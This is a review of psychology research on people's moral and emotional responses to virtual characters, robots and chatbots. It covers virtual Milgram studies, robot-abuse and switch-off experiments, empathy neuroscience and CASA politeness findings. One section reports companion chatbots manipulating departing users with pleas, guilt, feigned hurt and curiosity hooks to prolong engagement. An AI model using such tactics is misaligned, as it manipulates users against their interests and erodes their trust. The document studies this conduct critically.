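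Six of the 40 participants (15 percent) withdrew, four of them from the student group. In the earlier study, 26 percent of those who saw the Learner withdrew, but with samples this small, the underlying rates could be the same.

Thinking about science seemed to affect both behavior and stress. The science group waited an estimated 1.7 seconds longer than the student group before the last two shocks, with a 95 percent probability that the difference was above zero. They also emphasized the right answer more, though with a probability of only 81 percent. Yet their stress scores rose less, by an average of 15.8 points compared with 28.7. One might expect them to have been more upset if they cared more about the Learner.

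The researchers suggest that helping eased participants' consciences, because someone who had nearly given the Learner the answer could blame him for getting it wrong. Consistent with this, students in the science group who emphasized the correct answers more tended to report less stress, though the student group showed no such link. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they call it tentative.

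### Did people stop noticing the victim?

These measurements bear on an old dispute about why Milgram's participants obeyed. In his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram proposed that people can enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes rather than acting on their own. Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues take this to mean that obedient people become so absorbed in the authority's demands that they lose sight of what happens to the Learner. If so, we would not expect them to give him hints. The researchers conclude that people give shocks despite caring about the Learner, and that the agentic state explanation is therefore wrong.

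The rival view, engaged followership, holds that people hear both the Experimenter and the Learner, and follow whichever they identify with more. On this view, those who keep giving shocks believe in the purpose of the research. In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) restaged five of Milgram's conditions with 14 professional actors. Each actor had developed a character, and knew only that the character would take part in a psychology experiment. The actors whose characters identified more with the Experimenter than with the Learner tended to give higher shocks. Nearly all of them refused to continue after the last of Milgram's set replies, "You have no other choice". This reply most resembles an order, yet it was the least effective, which counts against the idea that people obey orders blindly. Its position could explain the refusals, since participants had already resisted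 three times before hearing it, but the order was also the least effective reply in another study that gave different replies to different people.

Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher, who helped develop the theory of engaged followership, also co-authored the 2018 virtual study. But Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues say they do not claim their findings as support for the theory, because they had not predicted how identifying with science would affect concern for the Learner and had allowed for either result. One could argue that people devoted to science would care less about a man who was holding up the experiment, or that they would care more because science requires decent treatment of research subjects. Since the theory is compatible with both results, neither supports it much.

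Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, defend Milgram but describe the agentic state as a loss of responsibility rather than attention. In their account, participants know they are hurting someone, and suffer for it, but feel that the Experimenter is responsible for the decision and the Learner for the mistakes. Louder readings of the right answer are not evidence against this version, which seems similar to the idea that participants who had given hints could blame the Learner for his errors.

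Some evidence counts against this version too. After the experiment, Milgram asked his participants to divide responsibility for the Learner's suffering between the Experimenter, the Learner and themselves. Those who had obeyed to the end assigned only slightly more responsibility to the Experimenter than to themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that people may judge their part differently after the session than they did while giving the shocks.

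They also challenge the evidence for engaged followership. Experts who read descriptions of Milgram's conditions thought that the best-known one would make people identify more with the Learner than with the Experimenter, yet obedience in it was among the highest. In another study, people obeyed just as readily when the researchers presented the memory test as commercial market research rather than science. The second finding is stronger evidence against engaged followership. Identification and obedience could still be strongly related overall despite one exceptional condition, but if people obey out of devotion to science, they should obey less when the test is presented as market research. Grzyb and Dolinski also point out that the order that failed contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave at any time, which would annoy anyone.

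Grzyb and Dolinski's own experiment used a human actor as the Learner, and participants believed the shocks were real. Half of the 80 participants first spent about eight minutes teaching him pairs of syllables, while the other half only tested him. The session ended at 150 volts. Nine of the 40 who had taught him refused to go that far, compared with four of the 40 who had not (p = 0.13). The Experimenter also had to urge on those who had taught him more often (p = 0.025). Grzyb and Dolinski think that teaching made people feel responsible for the Learner's errors and so kept them out of the agentic state. But teaching someone also creates a bond with him, and under the theory of engaged followership, that bond would explain the extra reluctance. They concede that engaged followership could predict either result, and they did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

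Neither theory directly explains why people hesitate to hurt a victim they know is not real. Both try to explain why ordinary people do serious harm, and no harm occurs in a virtual session. A volunteer who gives all 20 shocks to an animation may correctly believe that it cannot be hurt, and explaining that choice does not require a theory of obedience. A defender of the agentic state could add that nobody needs to disown responsibility for an injury that does not happen. The virtual studies are therefore better evidence about concern for the victim than about obedience. They make it hard to argue that following instructions stops people from noticing the victim, since participants responded even to an animated one, but they cannot show why people continue when they think the pain is real.

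### When the Experimenters are virtual too

Identifying with a virtual victim could still affect how people treat them, and one experiment tried to change whom participants identified with. In *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality*, Neyret, Navarro and colleagues (2020) had 40 men sit in a virtual bar, each in the body of a man whose group began to harass a woman sitting alone. The men then went through the scene again, half in the body of another man in the group and half in the woman's body. A control group of 20 other men visited the same bar when it was empty.

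A week later, all 60 participants put on a headset and met a female Learner. Three of the virtual men from the bar now ran the memory experiment and urged the participant on, claiming, for example, that women always exaggerate. After the ninth shock the Learner shouted, "Let me out of here!"

Fourteen of the 20 men who had been in the group of harassers twice gave more than 12 of the 20 shocks, compared with 10 of the 20 controls and seven of the 20 men who had been the woman. A Fisher test comparing the harasser group with the men who had been the woman gives p ≈ 0.06. The researchers' own model gives a 96 percent probability that having been the woman made men likelier to stop early than having been a harasser twice. When either group is compared with the controls, the probability of a difference is only about 80 percent. The study is therefore fair evidence that the two experiences had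 different effects, but it does not show whether one made men kinder, the other made them harsher, or both.

Neyret and colleagues had not expected that a second turn as a harasser might make men harsher. They invited the men who had taken that second turn back to experience the scene as the woman, but only five returned.

Twenty-nine of the 60 men had stopped by the tenth shock, and nearly all the others went to the end or close to it. Eighteen stopped after exactly nine shocks, at the Learner's first loud demand to be released. Milgram's records show the same pattern at 150 volts, but the London study does not. The cluster of men who stopped at that point strengthens the suspicion that the protest has a large influence on the decision to stop, though here too the Learner was visible whenever she objected.

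The men who stopped early found the scene much more plausible than those who continued, but reported no stronger sense of being in the room. If plausibility made them stop, that would be good evidence for Slater's account. But as in the pub study, the researchers asked only afterwards, and some of their questions were about behaviour, such as how far the participant had behaved as if the woman were a real person. A man who had just refused to go on hurting her would naturally give a high answer.

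The study does not establish whether people obey virtual authorities. Half of the controls gave nearly all the shocks with only virtual men urging them on, but they may have continued for the sake of the human researcher, who had set the task, was watching, and would end the session if they called her name. The high number of participants who stopped early does not show that virtual authorities are weak either, because the three men were openly contemptuous of the victim and she protested more violently than the Learner in London. Studies in which robots give the orders offer a more direct test.

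Afterward, each participant entered the virtual room again, and the woman told him that she was all right and had felt no pain. Most of the men were visibly relieved, even though they had known that she could not be hurt and her reassurance came from the same program that had displayed her pain.

### A robot as the Learner

Participants were less merciful to a robot. In *Robot Abuse*, Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005) asked 20 students and employees of the technical university in Eindhoven to give electric shocks to a robot on a table in front of them. The researchers told them they were testing a learning program that was sensitive to electricity. The robot had an expressive face, a synthetic voice, and arms that shook harder as the voltage rose. Its script followed Milgram's, with lines such as "My circuits cannot handle the voltage" and a refusal to go on. All 20 participants went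 to 450 volts.

Bartneck and colleagues compared this result with the condition in which Milgram's Learner sat in the same room, where 16 of 40 participants continued to the maximum shock. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and they concluded that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing humans. The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is poor evidence for it because the groups differed in more than the kind of victim. Milgram's men had lived in another country more than 40 years earlier and believed they were torturing someone. The participants in Eindhoven may have thought that the shocks did the robot no harm, or that the laboratory would repair it.

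A comparison with the virtual Learners looks fairer, because in those studies too no human being was in danger.

| Study | Victim | Who urged participants on | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slater and colleagues, visible Learner | Virtual woman | Human, who reminded them that they could stop | 6 of 23 |
| Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues | Virtual man | Human, who said "Please continue" and then offered to end the session | 6 of 40 |
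| Neyret and colleagues | Virtual woman | Three virtual men | 29 of 60 by the tenth shock |
| Bartneck and colleagues | Robot | Human, who urged them up to three times | 0 of 20 |

Fewer people stopped for the robot than for the virtual woman in London (p ≈ 0.02 on a Fisher test), but the difference between the robot and the virtual man of 2018 could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17). With no refusals among 20 people, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 17 percent, above the 15 percent who withdrew in 2018.

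The pressure differed as well. The Experimenter in Eindhoven met every objection by insisting, and people gave in, whereas the one in London kept reminding people that they were free to go. Some of the London volunteers who left might have stayed if he had pressed them three times, and some of the people in Eindhoven might have left if they had been given the same reminder. So the contrast cannot establish that a humanlike appearance protects a virtual character, or that a physical body does nothing for a robot. Some people in Milgram's laboratory defied an insistent Experimenter, and the contrast does show that a machine pleading in Milgram's words is not enough by itself to produce such defiance.

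People can also obey to the end while feeling a good deal of concern. The participants in Eindhoven showed compassion for the robot, according to the researchers, but the study recorded only the final voltage. In London, too, 17 of the 23 who saw the Learner gave every shock, and the waits and interviews showed that many of them had disliked it. Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, retell the robot experiment but give the London figure as 17 of 20, which makes the two results look more alike than they were. They also concede that their scale may have been too short. If everyone reaches the maximum, the experiment cannot distinguish people who would have gone further from people who were close to refusing.

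Bartneck and Hu therefore tried a more drastic experiment. They gave 25 students a small crawling robot that followed the light of a torch, let them play with it for three minutes, then handed them a hammer and told them to kill it. The cover story was that the robot had not become intelligent enough and must not pass on its genes. If a student hesitated, the Experimenter insisted that it was absolutely necessary for the study. The number of hits depended on whether the robot had been good or bad at following the light (p = 0.045), but the amount of damage did not. Bartneck and Hu had also planned to time the students' hesitation, the kind of measure on which the London groups differed most, but had to give this up because a camera fault left two-thirds of the recordings without sound.

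## Why displays of pain and pleading disturb people

The volunteers who shocked the London Learner or the Eindhoven robot often felt bad about it, but that doesn't show that they cared about the victim. Psychologists distinguish personal distress, which is a person's own discomfort at another's suffering, from empathic concern, which is feeling directed at the other's welfare. Getting away relieves personal distress, but only an improvement in the other's situation relieves empathic concern. Someone who only wants relief from an artificial character's screams therefore has as much reason to turn off the sound as to stop hurting the character.

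### From a cry to a feeling

Concern and distress seem to begin in the same way. A cry, grimace or flinch arouses the observer almost at once, without any decision to react. What happens next is less certain. On one account described by Cheetham and colleagues in *Virtual milgram* (2009), the observer's brain partly reproduces the other's feeling, which researchers call affect sharing. An observer who controls this arousal and remains aware that the pain belongs to someone else can go on to feel concern. If the arousal becomes overwhelming, the observer feels distress instead.

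On the other account, cries and contorted faces are unpleasant in themselves, and people react to them without sharing or representing what the other feels, much as they might wince at a car alarm. An animation could then distress people whatever they believe about its inner life, as long as the display is convincing.

Affect sharing does not depend entirely on belief either. Cheetham and colleagues cite an experiment in which brain areas linked to sharing pain still responded when people watched needles enter a hand they knew was numb. However, the hand belonged to a person who could normally have felt the needle.

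### Batson's escape test

Distress at another person's suffering and concern for that person can both lead people to help, so researchers can't infer which one people feel from helping alone. To distinguish the two, the psychologist Daniel Batson gave people an easy way to leave. Distressed people can relieve their distress by leaving, so they should help less when leaving is easy. An easy exit should make little difference to people who feel concern, because the other person would still be suffering after they left.

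*Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* describes the best-known version of this experiment. Women watched on a monitor as a young woman called Elaine received uncomfortable electric shocks. They did not know that Elaine was fictional. The researchers told some of them that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, which should arouse concern, and told others that she was very different. The women then learned that Elaine was especially sensitive to the shocks and that they could take her place. If they refused, some could leave, while others had to stay and watch. Being able to leave reduced volunteering among women who thought Elaine was different from them, but not among those who thought she was similar.

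More than half a dozen experiments have used this reasoning, according to In-Mind's *Altruism*, and people with little concern have consistently helped less when escape was easy. Batson and Shaw argue in *Evidence for Altruism* (1991) that concern produces a genuine wish to benefit the other person. But leaving the room may not be a complete escape, because people who identify with Elaine might expect to feel guilty afterwards and help to avoid that. Telling people that a victim resembles them may also make her seem like one of their own group, as the football shirt did in the virtual pub.

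Volunteers in the virtual obedience experiments could leave, but the experiments don't meet the conditions of Batson's test because leaving ended the Learner's shocks as well as her protests. A volunteer could therefore have left out of concern for her or from a wish to get away. Stressing the right answers could also have come from either motive, since a correct answer prevented both the shock and the scream. In the harassment study, the men whom the virtual woman reassured at the end were relieved. The shocks were already over, so their relief looks more like concern, or guilt, than a wish to get away.

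### Shocking a virtual Learner in a brain scanner

Cheetham and colleagues looked for the difference in the brain. They adapted the London scenario for 16 female students at the University of Zurich, who lay in a scanner and saw the virtual Learner in a head-mounted display. The researchers told them very clearly that neither the Learner nor her pain was real. Each student completed 75 trials, 54 of which required a shock of 75, 150 or 225 volts. After each shock, the student watched the Learner scream and grimace for three seconds. If the student did not press the button in time, she saw a message saying that she must. All but two students gave every shock, though they were slower to press the shock button than the button for a correct answer.

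The researchers compared the students' brain activity while they watched the Learner in pain with their brain activity while they watched her after a correct answer. The anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, which are usually active both when people feel pain and when they see someone else in pain, did not respond more to the Learner's pain, even at a very lenient statistical threshold. The amygdala, which is involved in reactions to fear and threat, did respond more, as did several frontal areas. Stronger shocks, which made the Learner react more violently, did not increase the response.

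The students had also filled in a questionnaire about how they generally react to other people. Those who tend to become anxious when others are upset, a trait called personal distress, showed more activity in the amygdala and frontal areas while the Learner was in pain. Students who easily imagine themselves in the lives of fictional characters, a trait called fantasy, also showed more activity in some areas. Scores for empathic concern and for taking another person's point of view did not predict activity. Cheetham and colleagues take the results as a sign that the scene aroused personal distress rather than empathic concern.

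Sixteen people are too few to support that conclusion. A trait had to correlate with brain activity at about 0.7 to pass the main threshold, and at more than 0.4 to pass the most lenient one, so the study could easily have missed a weaker link with empathic concern. The cingulate and insula may also have been active throughout because the students were tense in every trial, in which case the comparison would have cancelled this activity out. Most of the students later said the Learner's face had expressed anger, so some of the brain response may have been a reaction to her apparent anger rather than her suffering.

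### The same question with a real victim

Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) used a living victim in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*. Participants came in pairs, one lying in a scanner and the other sitting in a nearby control room with electrodes on one hand. The person in the scanner told either a human assistant or a simple robot to give or withhold a mildly painful shock, and watched the victim's hand on video. In some rounds they made the decision themselves, and in others they passed on the experimenter's orders. The person in the scanner earned five euro cents for each shock. In the 23 people whose scans the researchers analysed, the cingulate and insula responded more when the victim received a shock than when they did not.

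Caspar and colleagues contrast this with the Zurich result and call the reality of the pain a critical difference. It probably matters, but the studies also differed in other ways. Caspar's participants had felt the shocks while the researchers were setting the strength, so they knew what the victim was feeling. They also watched a twitching hand instead of a screaming face. The researchers excluded 12 people who gave too few shocks to analyse, and these may have been the people most reluctant to hurt anyone. A better test would show two groups the same hand and tell only one group that it belonged to a real person.

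Inferring a feeling from an active brain area is risky. De Borst and de Gelder point out that the insula takes part in tasks as varied as disgust, mental imagery and monitoring conflict. Whether it is active therefore does not prove whether someone shares a victim's pain or feels only distress. Caspar and colleagues guarded against this problem by also testing for a pattern of activity across the whole brain, which other researchers had derived from people looking at pictures of body parts in pain. The pattern appeared when the victim received shocks. The Zurich study relied only on individual brain areas and questionnaire scores.

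### Brain responses to robots in pain

Robots have produced brain responses closer to those that human victims produce. In *Neural correlates of empathy towards robots*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Schulte and colleagues showed 14 people in a scanner videos of a human, a robot that looked like a baby dinosaur, and an inanimate object, each being treated affectionately or violently. Violence against the human and against the robot activated similar parts of the limbic system, a group of brain structures involved in emotion. However, Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, report that activity on the right side was stronger when the victim was human.

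Suzuki and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp and can track responses to the millisecond. Fifteen students looked at photographs of human and robot hands. In some, a knife was cutting a finger, and in others the knife lay a short distance away. Between 350 and 500 milliseconds after a picture appeared, painful scenes produced a larger response than harmless ones only for human hands. Between 500 and 650 milliseconds, they did so for both kinds of hand. The researchers suggest that people find it harder to take a robot's perspective, but the difference between human and robot hands in the earlier period was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). A knife cutting a finger may also hold people's attention whether or not they feel anything for the person or robot.

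A larger study found no significant difference between brain responses to humans and robots, but its method may not have been sensitive enough. Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, used light sensors on the scalp to measure blood oxygen at the front of the brain while 39 students looked at human and robot faces, some pierced by a needle. The students rated the humans as being in more pain than the robots. Their brain responses also did not differ between pierced and untouched faces, so the lack of a difference between humans and robots is poor evidence that the brain treats them alike.

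One of Chin's results agrees with the Zurich study. At one sensor position, students who scored higher on personal distress showed more brain activity when they saw pierced faces, both human and robot. No other empathy scale predicted brain activity. Two small studies with different methods have therefore linked this trait to responses to artificial victims. Since Chin and colleagues found the link for human faces too, the trait may simply identify people who find any sign of pain upsetting.

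### Robots that people switch off

A plea adds a request to a display of suffering. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of a plea directly. The 85 participants, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. They planned a week's activities and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept strictly to the task with others. The experimenter then told participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they wanted to. In half the sessions, the robot said, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared of staying in the dark.

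Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the robot object to being switched off left it on, compared with one of the 42 who did not (p < 0.001). Those who switched it off despite its objection waited 10 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds for those whose robot had not objected. The robot's earlier friendliness did not significantly affect how many people switched it off. People whose robot had been businesslike until it pleaded waited longest, averaging 14.4 seconds. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that its sudden emotion clashed with the impression they had formed. If so, part of their hesitation came from surprise rather than mercy. The waits in this group also varied widely, so a few very slow people may have raised the average considerably.

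This experiment is better evidence that pleading affects people than the obedience studies are, because the robot looked and behaved the same in both conditions until it objected. But the robot expressed its request and its fear together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Some participants said they felt sorry for the robot or did not want to act against its will, while others said they were curious about what it would do next or afraid of doing something wrong. Leaving the robot on required no sacrifice, which makes this a weak test of concern, and 30 of the 43 still switched it off.

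People can hesitate to switch off a robot even when it doesn't plead. In a 2007 experiment by Bartneck and three colleagues, summarised by Horstmann and colleagues, participants took three times as long to switch off a robot that had made agreeable or intelligent suggestions during a game. Since a friendly manner alone had no such effect in the later experiment, the robot's apparent intelligence may have mattered more than its friendliness. In *It was Tragic* (2025), participants interpreted even a robot's standard way of turning itself off in dramatically negative terms.

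### Chatbots that plead with their users

Some commercial chatbots now plead with people who try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 200 goodbyes to each of six companion apps, which offer an artificial friend, partner or confidant. Five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving in 37 percent of their replies, and about a fifth of these attempts implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. The sixth, a mental wellness app, made no attempt to keep the user.

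The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion that ran on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. At the end, participants had to send a goodbye, after which they could leave or keep talking. The companion answered each participant's goodbye with one of six replies.

| Reply to the goodbye | Mean time until the participant left | Mean number of further messages |
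|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A plea not to leave, because it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

All the manipulative replies kept people longer than a plain goodbye, but the plea was the least effective of them. Guilt did not explain why people stayed, judging by participants' ratings of their feelings. Curiosity helped explain why the hint worked, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages in all five manipulative conditions. Of the people who answered the plea, about 54 percent were polite and 21 percent pushed back. One participant reassured a pleading companion that it had "been more than enough",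 while another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that guilt would matter after such a short acquaintance. Someone who has confided in a companion for months may find a plea much harder to ignore, and this experiment cannot rule that out.

Other studies have found more sympathy. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), 38 participants who had met a chatbot that expressed emotion said its display aroused their sympathy and made them want to comfort it. Twenty-eight participants gave empathy as their reason for helping a chatbot with its task. But these answers to researchers' questions do not show what the same people would do if they could close the chat window. Emotional language can also irritate people. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), some users of a challenging, emotive chatbot felt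 guilty and uncomfortable instead of reflecting on what it said, and one was annoyed that it was "trying so hard to convey a human emotion".

### Why distress may not protect an agent

A user who finds a chatbot's pleading unpleasant can nearly always escape by closing, muting or deleting it. In Batson's experiments, an easy escape reduced helping among people who felt little concern. *Why help others?* describes the view that distressed people are more inclined to get away than to help. If artificial agents mainly arouse personal distress, more convincing displays of suffering could drive users away without making them kinder.

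The last experiment by De Freitas and colleagues is consistent with this. Manipulative replies made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, and needy or coercive language had some of the worst effects. However, the researchers did not measure whether people actually deleted the app. People who resented the manipulation would also want to quit, even if the chatbot's supposed suffering had not distressed them.

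Deletion is also hard to interpret using Batson's test. A participant who walked away from Elaine left her in pain, but a user might think that deleting a chatbot ends its troubles. Another might think that deletion is the worst thing that could happen to it, as Horstmann's robot implied about being switched off. A user could therefore delete a chatbot out of distress or out of a kind of concern, so researchers would need to ask users what they thought deletion did.

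Distress doesn't always make people leave. In four experiments, *Personal distress and the influence of bystanders on responding to an emergency* found that people prone to personal distress responded faster to an emergency when no bystanders were present, but were less ready to act when there were bystanders. People talking to a chatbot are often alone. A distressed user may do whatever ends the display soonest. If a kind word calms the chatbot, even a user who feels no concern for it has a reason to offer one, but if the chatbot keeps pleading, closing the app brings relief sooner.

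## Social habits applied to machines

People sometimes speak kindly even to a machine that shows no distress and has no face. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University argued that people apply the social rules of human contact to machines in general, a claim known as "computers are social actors", or CASA. If they are right, a few social cues, such as text that responds to the user, are enough to produce some moral responses to artificial agents, even without a convincing scene or a display of pain. The claim became famous through an experiment on politeness, but a much larger study failed to replicate that experiment's result.

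### The politeness experiment

People usually give kinder feedback on someone's work when that person asks for it than when someone else does. In a 1994 experiment, Nass and two colleagues tested whether people extend the same courtesy to a computer. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the procedure in detail.

The participants were Stanford undergraduates. Each sat at a desktop computer that presented 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The program told every participant that they had answered the same eight questions correctly, and it praised its own teaching as it went through the results. This praise made the polite response obvious. Otherwise the researchers avoided anything that might seem human. The program had no voice or picture, and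 it referred to itself as "this computer", never as "I".

Participants then rated the session on 21 adjectives, such as "friendly" and "helpful". Ten did this on the computer that had taught them, and ten on an identical computer in another room. On an index that combined the ratings, those who stayed averaged 5.6, compared with 4.5 for those who moved, a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Those who stayed also gave more uniform answers, which the researchers took as a sign that they were telling white lies.

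Politeness towards the people who wrote the program is unlikely to explain the difference. The same people had written it whichever computer the students used for their answers, so politeness towards them should have raised both averages equally. Another possible explanation is that walking to another room gave people a moment for their feelings to subside.

### Following a rule without believing in a person

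Nass and Youngme Moon attributed such results in 2000 to what they called mindlessness. As *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) describes their argument, people learn scripts for familiar social situations, such as ordering a beer, and can follow them with little thought. A computer that uses language and takes turns gives cues that normally come from a person. These cues activate the script, and the user follows it without considering that a computer does not need courtesy.

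Responding socially to a machine differs from believing that it is a person or has some human qualities. Reeves and Nass thought that seeing human qualities in a machine takes effort and is hard to keep up, whereas the social response takes no effort. In their words, "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic". A student could therefore flatter the computer and, a minute later, sincerely deny that it had feelings. Asking people what they believe about machines would not reveal whether they follow social rules when using them.

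Reeves and Nass also offered an evolutionary reason. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was alive and usually human, so the brain had no need for a separate response to machines. They concluded that everybody responds socially to machines, whatever their age or knowledge of technology. Among many similar results, Nass's team reported that people rated a computer more favourably if the researchers had called it their teammate, and thought a computer with a female voice knew more about love and relationships than one with a male voice.

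According to CASA, a machine must show "enough" social cues to trigger a social response, and it must seem to be the source of its messages rather than a channel for someone else's. Gambino and colleagues admit, however, that nobody can say in general how many cues are enough. A defender of CASA can therefore explain away a negative result by saying that the machine showed too few, unless the experiment uses a machine that has already produced the effect.

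### The replication

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, whose average age was 23, using a modern computer but the original script. This time the two groups gave the same average rating, 5.7 (d = −0.03, where d is the difference between the groups measured in standard deviations). The answers of those who stayed at the same computer were also no more uniform. The 95 percent confidence interval for d runs from about −0.4 to 0.3, which rules out anything close to the original effect but not a slight politeness effect.

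Heyselaar mentions one possible flaw in the test. People now expect computers to share data over a network, so participants in the other room may have assumed that the first computer would have access to their answers, and been polite too. The averages are closer to the 5.6 of the polite group in 1994 than to the 4.5 of the franker group, which is consistent with this explanation. But the Dutch students may have liked the lesson more than the Stanford students did 30 years earlier, and Heyselaar did not ask participants what they assumed about the network.

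If the result is right, it counts against the claim that age and experience make no difference, but it does not show why the effect was missing. Researchers have several explanations.

Heyselaar's own explanation is that people respond socially to technology only while it is new. The students of the early 1990s used computers every day, but mostly for e-mail and word processing, so a computer that taught them and commented on their answers was new to them. Heyselaar cites evidence that people responded socially to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot that asked for help in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. It is hard to see why a text chatbot was old technology in 2003 when a talking navigation system was still new two years later. Unless researchers measure novelty separately, they can decide after the fact that a machine was new if people responded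 socially to it.

Before the replication, Gambino and colleagues proposed instead that people have learned separate scripts for machines. Someone who has used voice assistants for years may give them commands as thoughtlessly as people once said "please" to a computer. On this view, the response is still automatic, but it no longer copies how people treat each other. Unlike the novelty explanation, this proposal implies that the habits people learn with machines could include courtesies as well as commands.

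The original effect may also have been smaller than it looked. With ten people in each group, only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more would have been statistically significant. If people's real courtesy towards the computer was smaller than that, any significant result would have overestimated it. A weak original effect would explain the failed replication without any change in people or machines. The replication's result is consistent with all of these explanations, so it cannot show on its own which is right.

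### Which responses match those to humans

A single experiment on politeness provides little evidence about other social habits. The meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues covers 23 kinds of response to artificial and human partners. In the table, a negative number means people showed less of the response to the artificial partner than to the human one.

| Response | Difference (Hedges' g) | 95% confidence interval |
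|---|---|---|
| Crediting the partner with intentional action | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
| Helping and sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Judging the partner competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Moral engagement | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Liking the partner | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Saying that they trust the partner | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
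| Adapting to the partner | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 |
| Disclosing personal information | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |

"Adapting" here includes taking the partner's advice, matching its movements or way of speaking, and keeping a suitable distance from it. People did these things to about the same extent with machines as with humans, and the narrow interval makes a sizeable difference unlikely. The literal claim that people treat machines like other people does not hold for helping and moral engagement. The studies of each of these responses also produced very similar results, although there were only nine on helping and eight on moral engagement.

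People could produce this pattern just by calculating what benefits them, so it does not necessarily mean that they have social habits of coordination but not of kindness. Adapting to a partner usually helps a person do well at the task, whether or not the partner is human. Helping and sharing require giving something up and mainly benefit the other side. Zhou and colleagues similarly conclude that people value agents as instruments but not for their own sake.

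But people can respond less strongly to machines than to humans and still respond to them. The meta-analysis compared machines with humans, not with objects that give no social cues, so it cannot show how much of people's kindness to machines came from habit. The politeness experiment was better designed for that purpose because it compared two ways of treating the same machine.

Some of the differences depended on study design. Participants who only read a description of a partner and imagined dealing with it rated the machine much lower than the human on qualities such as rapport and empathy (g = −0.71), while those who dealt with the partner live rated the two about the same (g = 0.08). The gap in responsibility was also smaller in live studies, −0.19 compared with −0.63, though the live figure comes from only three studies. This is roughly what CASA predicts, since people who imagine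 a machine have time to remember what they think of machines. But imagined encounters also leave out the conversation, and people may have rated live machines higher because the machines were more pleasant to talk to than they had expected.

### Including a machine that others leave out

People can be upset at being left out of a game even when the other players are machines. *Mobile Health Interventions* summarises an experiment by Zadro and colleagues using the ball-tossing game Cyberball. Participants who rarely received the ball felt angrier and had a weaker sense of belonging, including those who knew that a computer controlled the other players and that a script fixed every throw. Rubo and Neumann's point also applies here, since these participants may only have been frustrated at having nothing to do.

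In *Humans mindlessly treat AI virtual agents as social beings*, Zhou, Porat and Van Zalk (2024) had 244 participants play an online ball-tossing game with a human and an AI agent. In some games, the human threw the ball only to the participant. Participants then tended to throw to the neglected agent, as people do for a neglected human, and felt more sympathy for it. But they did not think less of the player who had left it out, whereas people usually dislike someone who excludes a human.

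Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that participants followed a norm of inclusion during the game without regarding the agent as comparable to a person. This fits CASA well, since participants treated the agent socially in the moment but made no corresponding moral judgment afterwards. Still, throwing the ball to the agent required no sacrifice, and a participant who merely wanted a livelier game for three would have done the same. Testing whether people also throw to a player with no social features, such as a basket, would help distinguish these explanations.

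Younger participants were less likely to include the agent, and no other participant characteristic made a difference. This contradicts the claim that everyone responds alike, and fits the idea that people who grow up with talking machines learn to treat them differently. Brogan, in *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study*, adds that participants were aged 18 to 62 and that the older ones more often perceived the game as unfair. The age difference may therefore have less to do with machines than with how readily people notice unfairness, or how strictly they observe manners with anyone.

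### Leaving a robot a choice

A subtler kind of consideration is leaving someone else a choice. If a tray holds two blue pens and one black one, a person who takes a blue pen instead of the black one lets the next person choose a colour. Psychologists call this socially mindful. In earlier online experiments, people did not do this more often for a robot, but they had seen only a picture and a description of it.

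In *One size fits all?* (2026), Nientimp, Müller and colleagues lent 32 people a small toy robot called Cozmo, which can recognise faces, display emotions and play games. Participants kept it at home for three days and spent at least 20 minutes a day with it. By the end they found it more humanlike, but they were no more considerate when Cozmo would choose after them than when they chose for themselves alone (p = 0.60 on the first day, with no significant change by the third). Those who found it most humanlike by the third day tended to be the least considerate, though this trend was not quite significant (p = 0.053).

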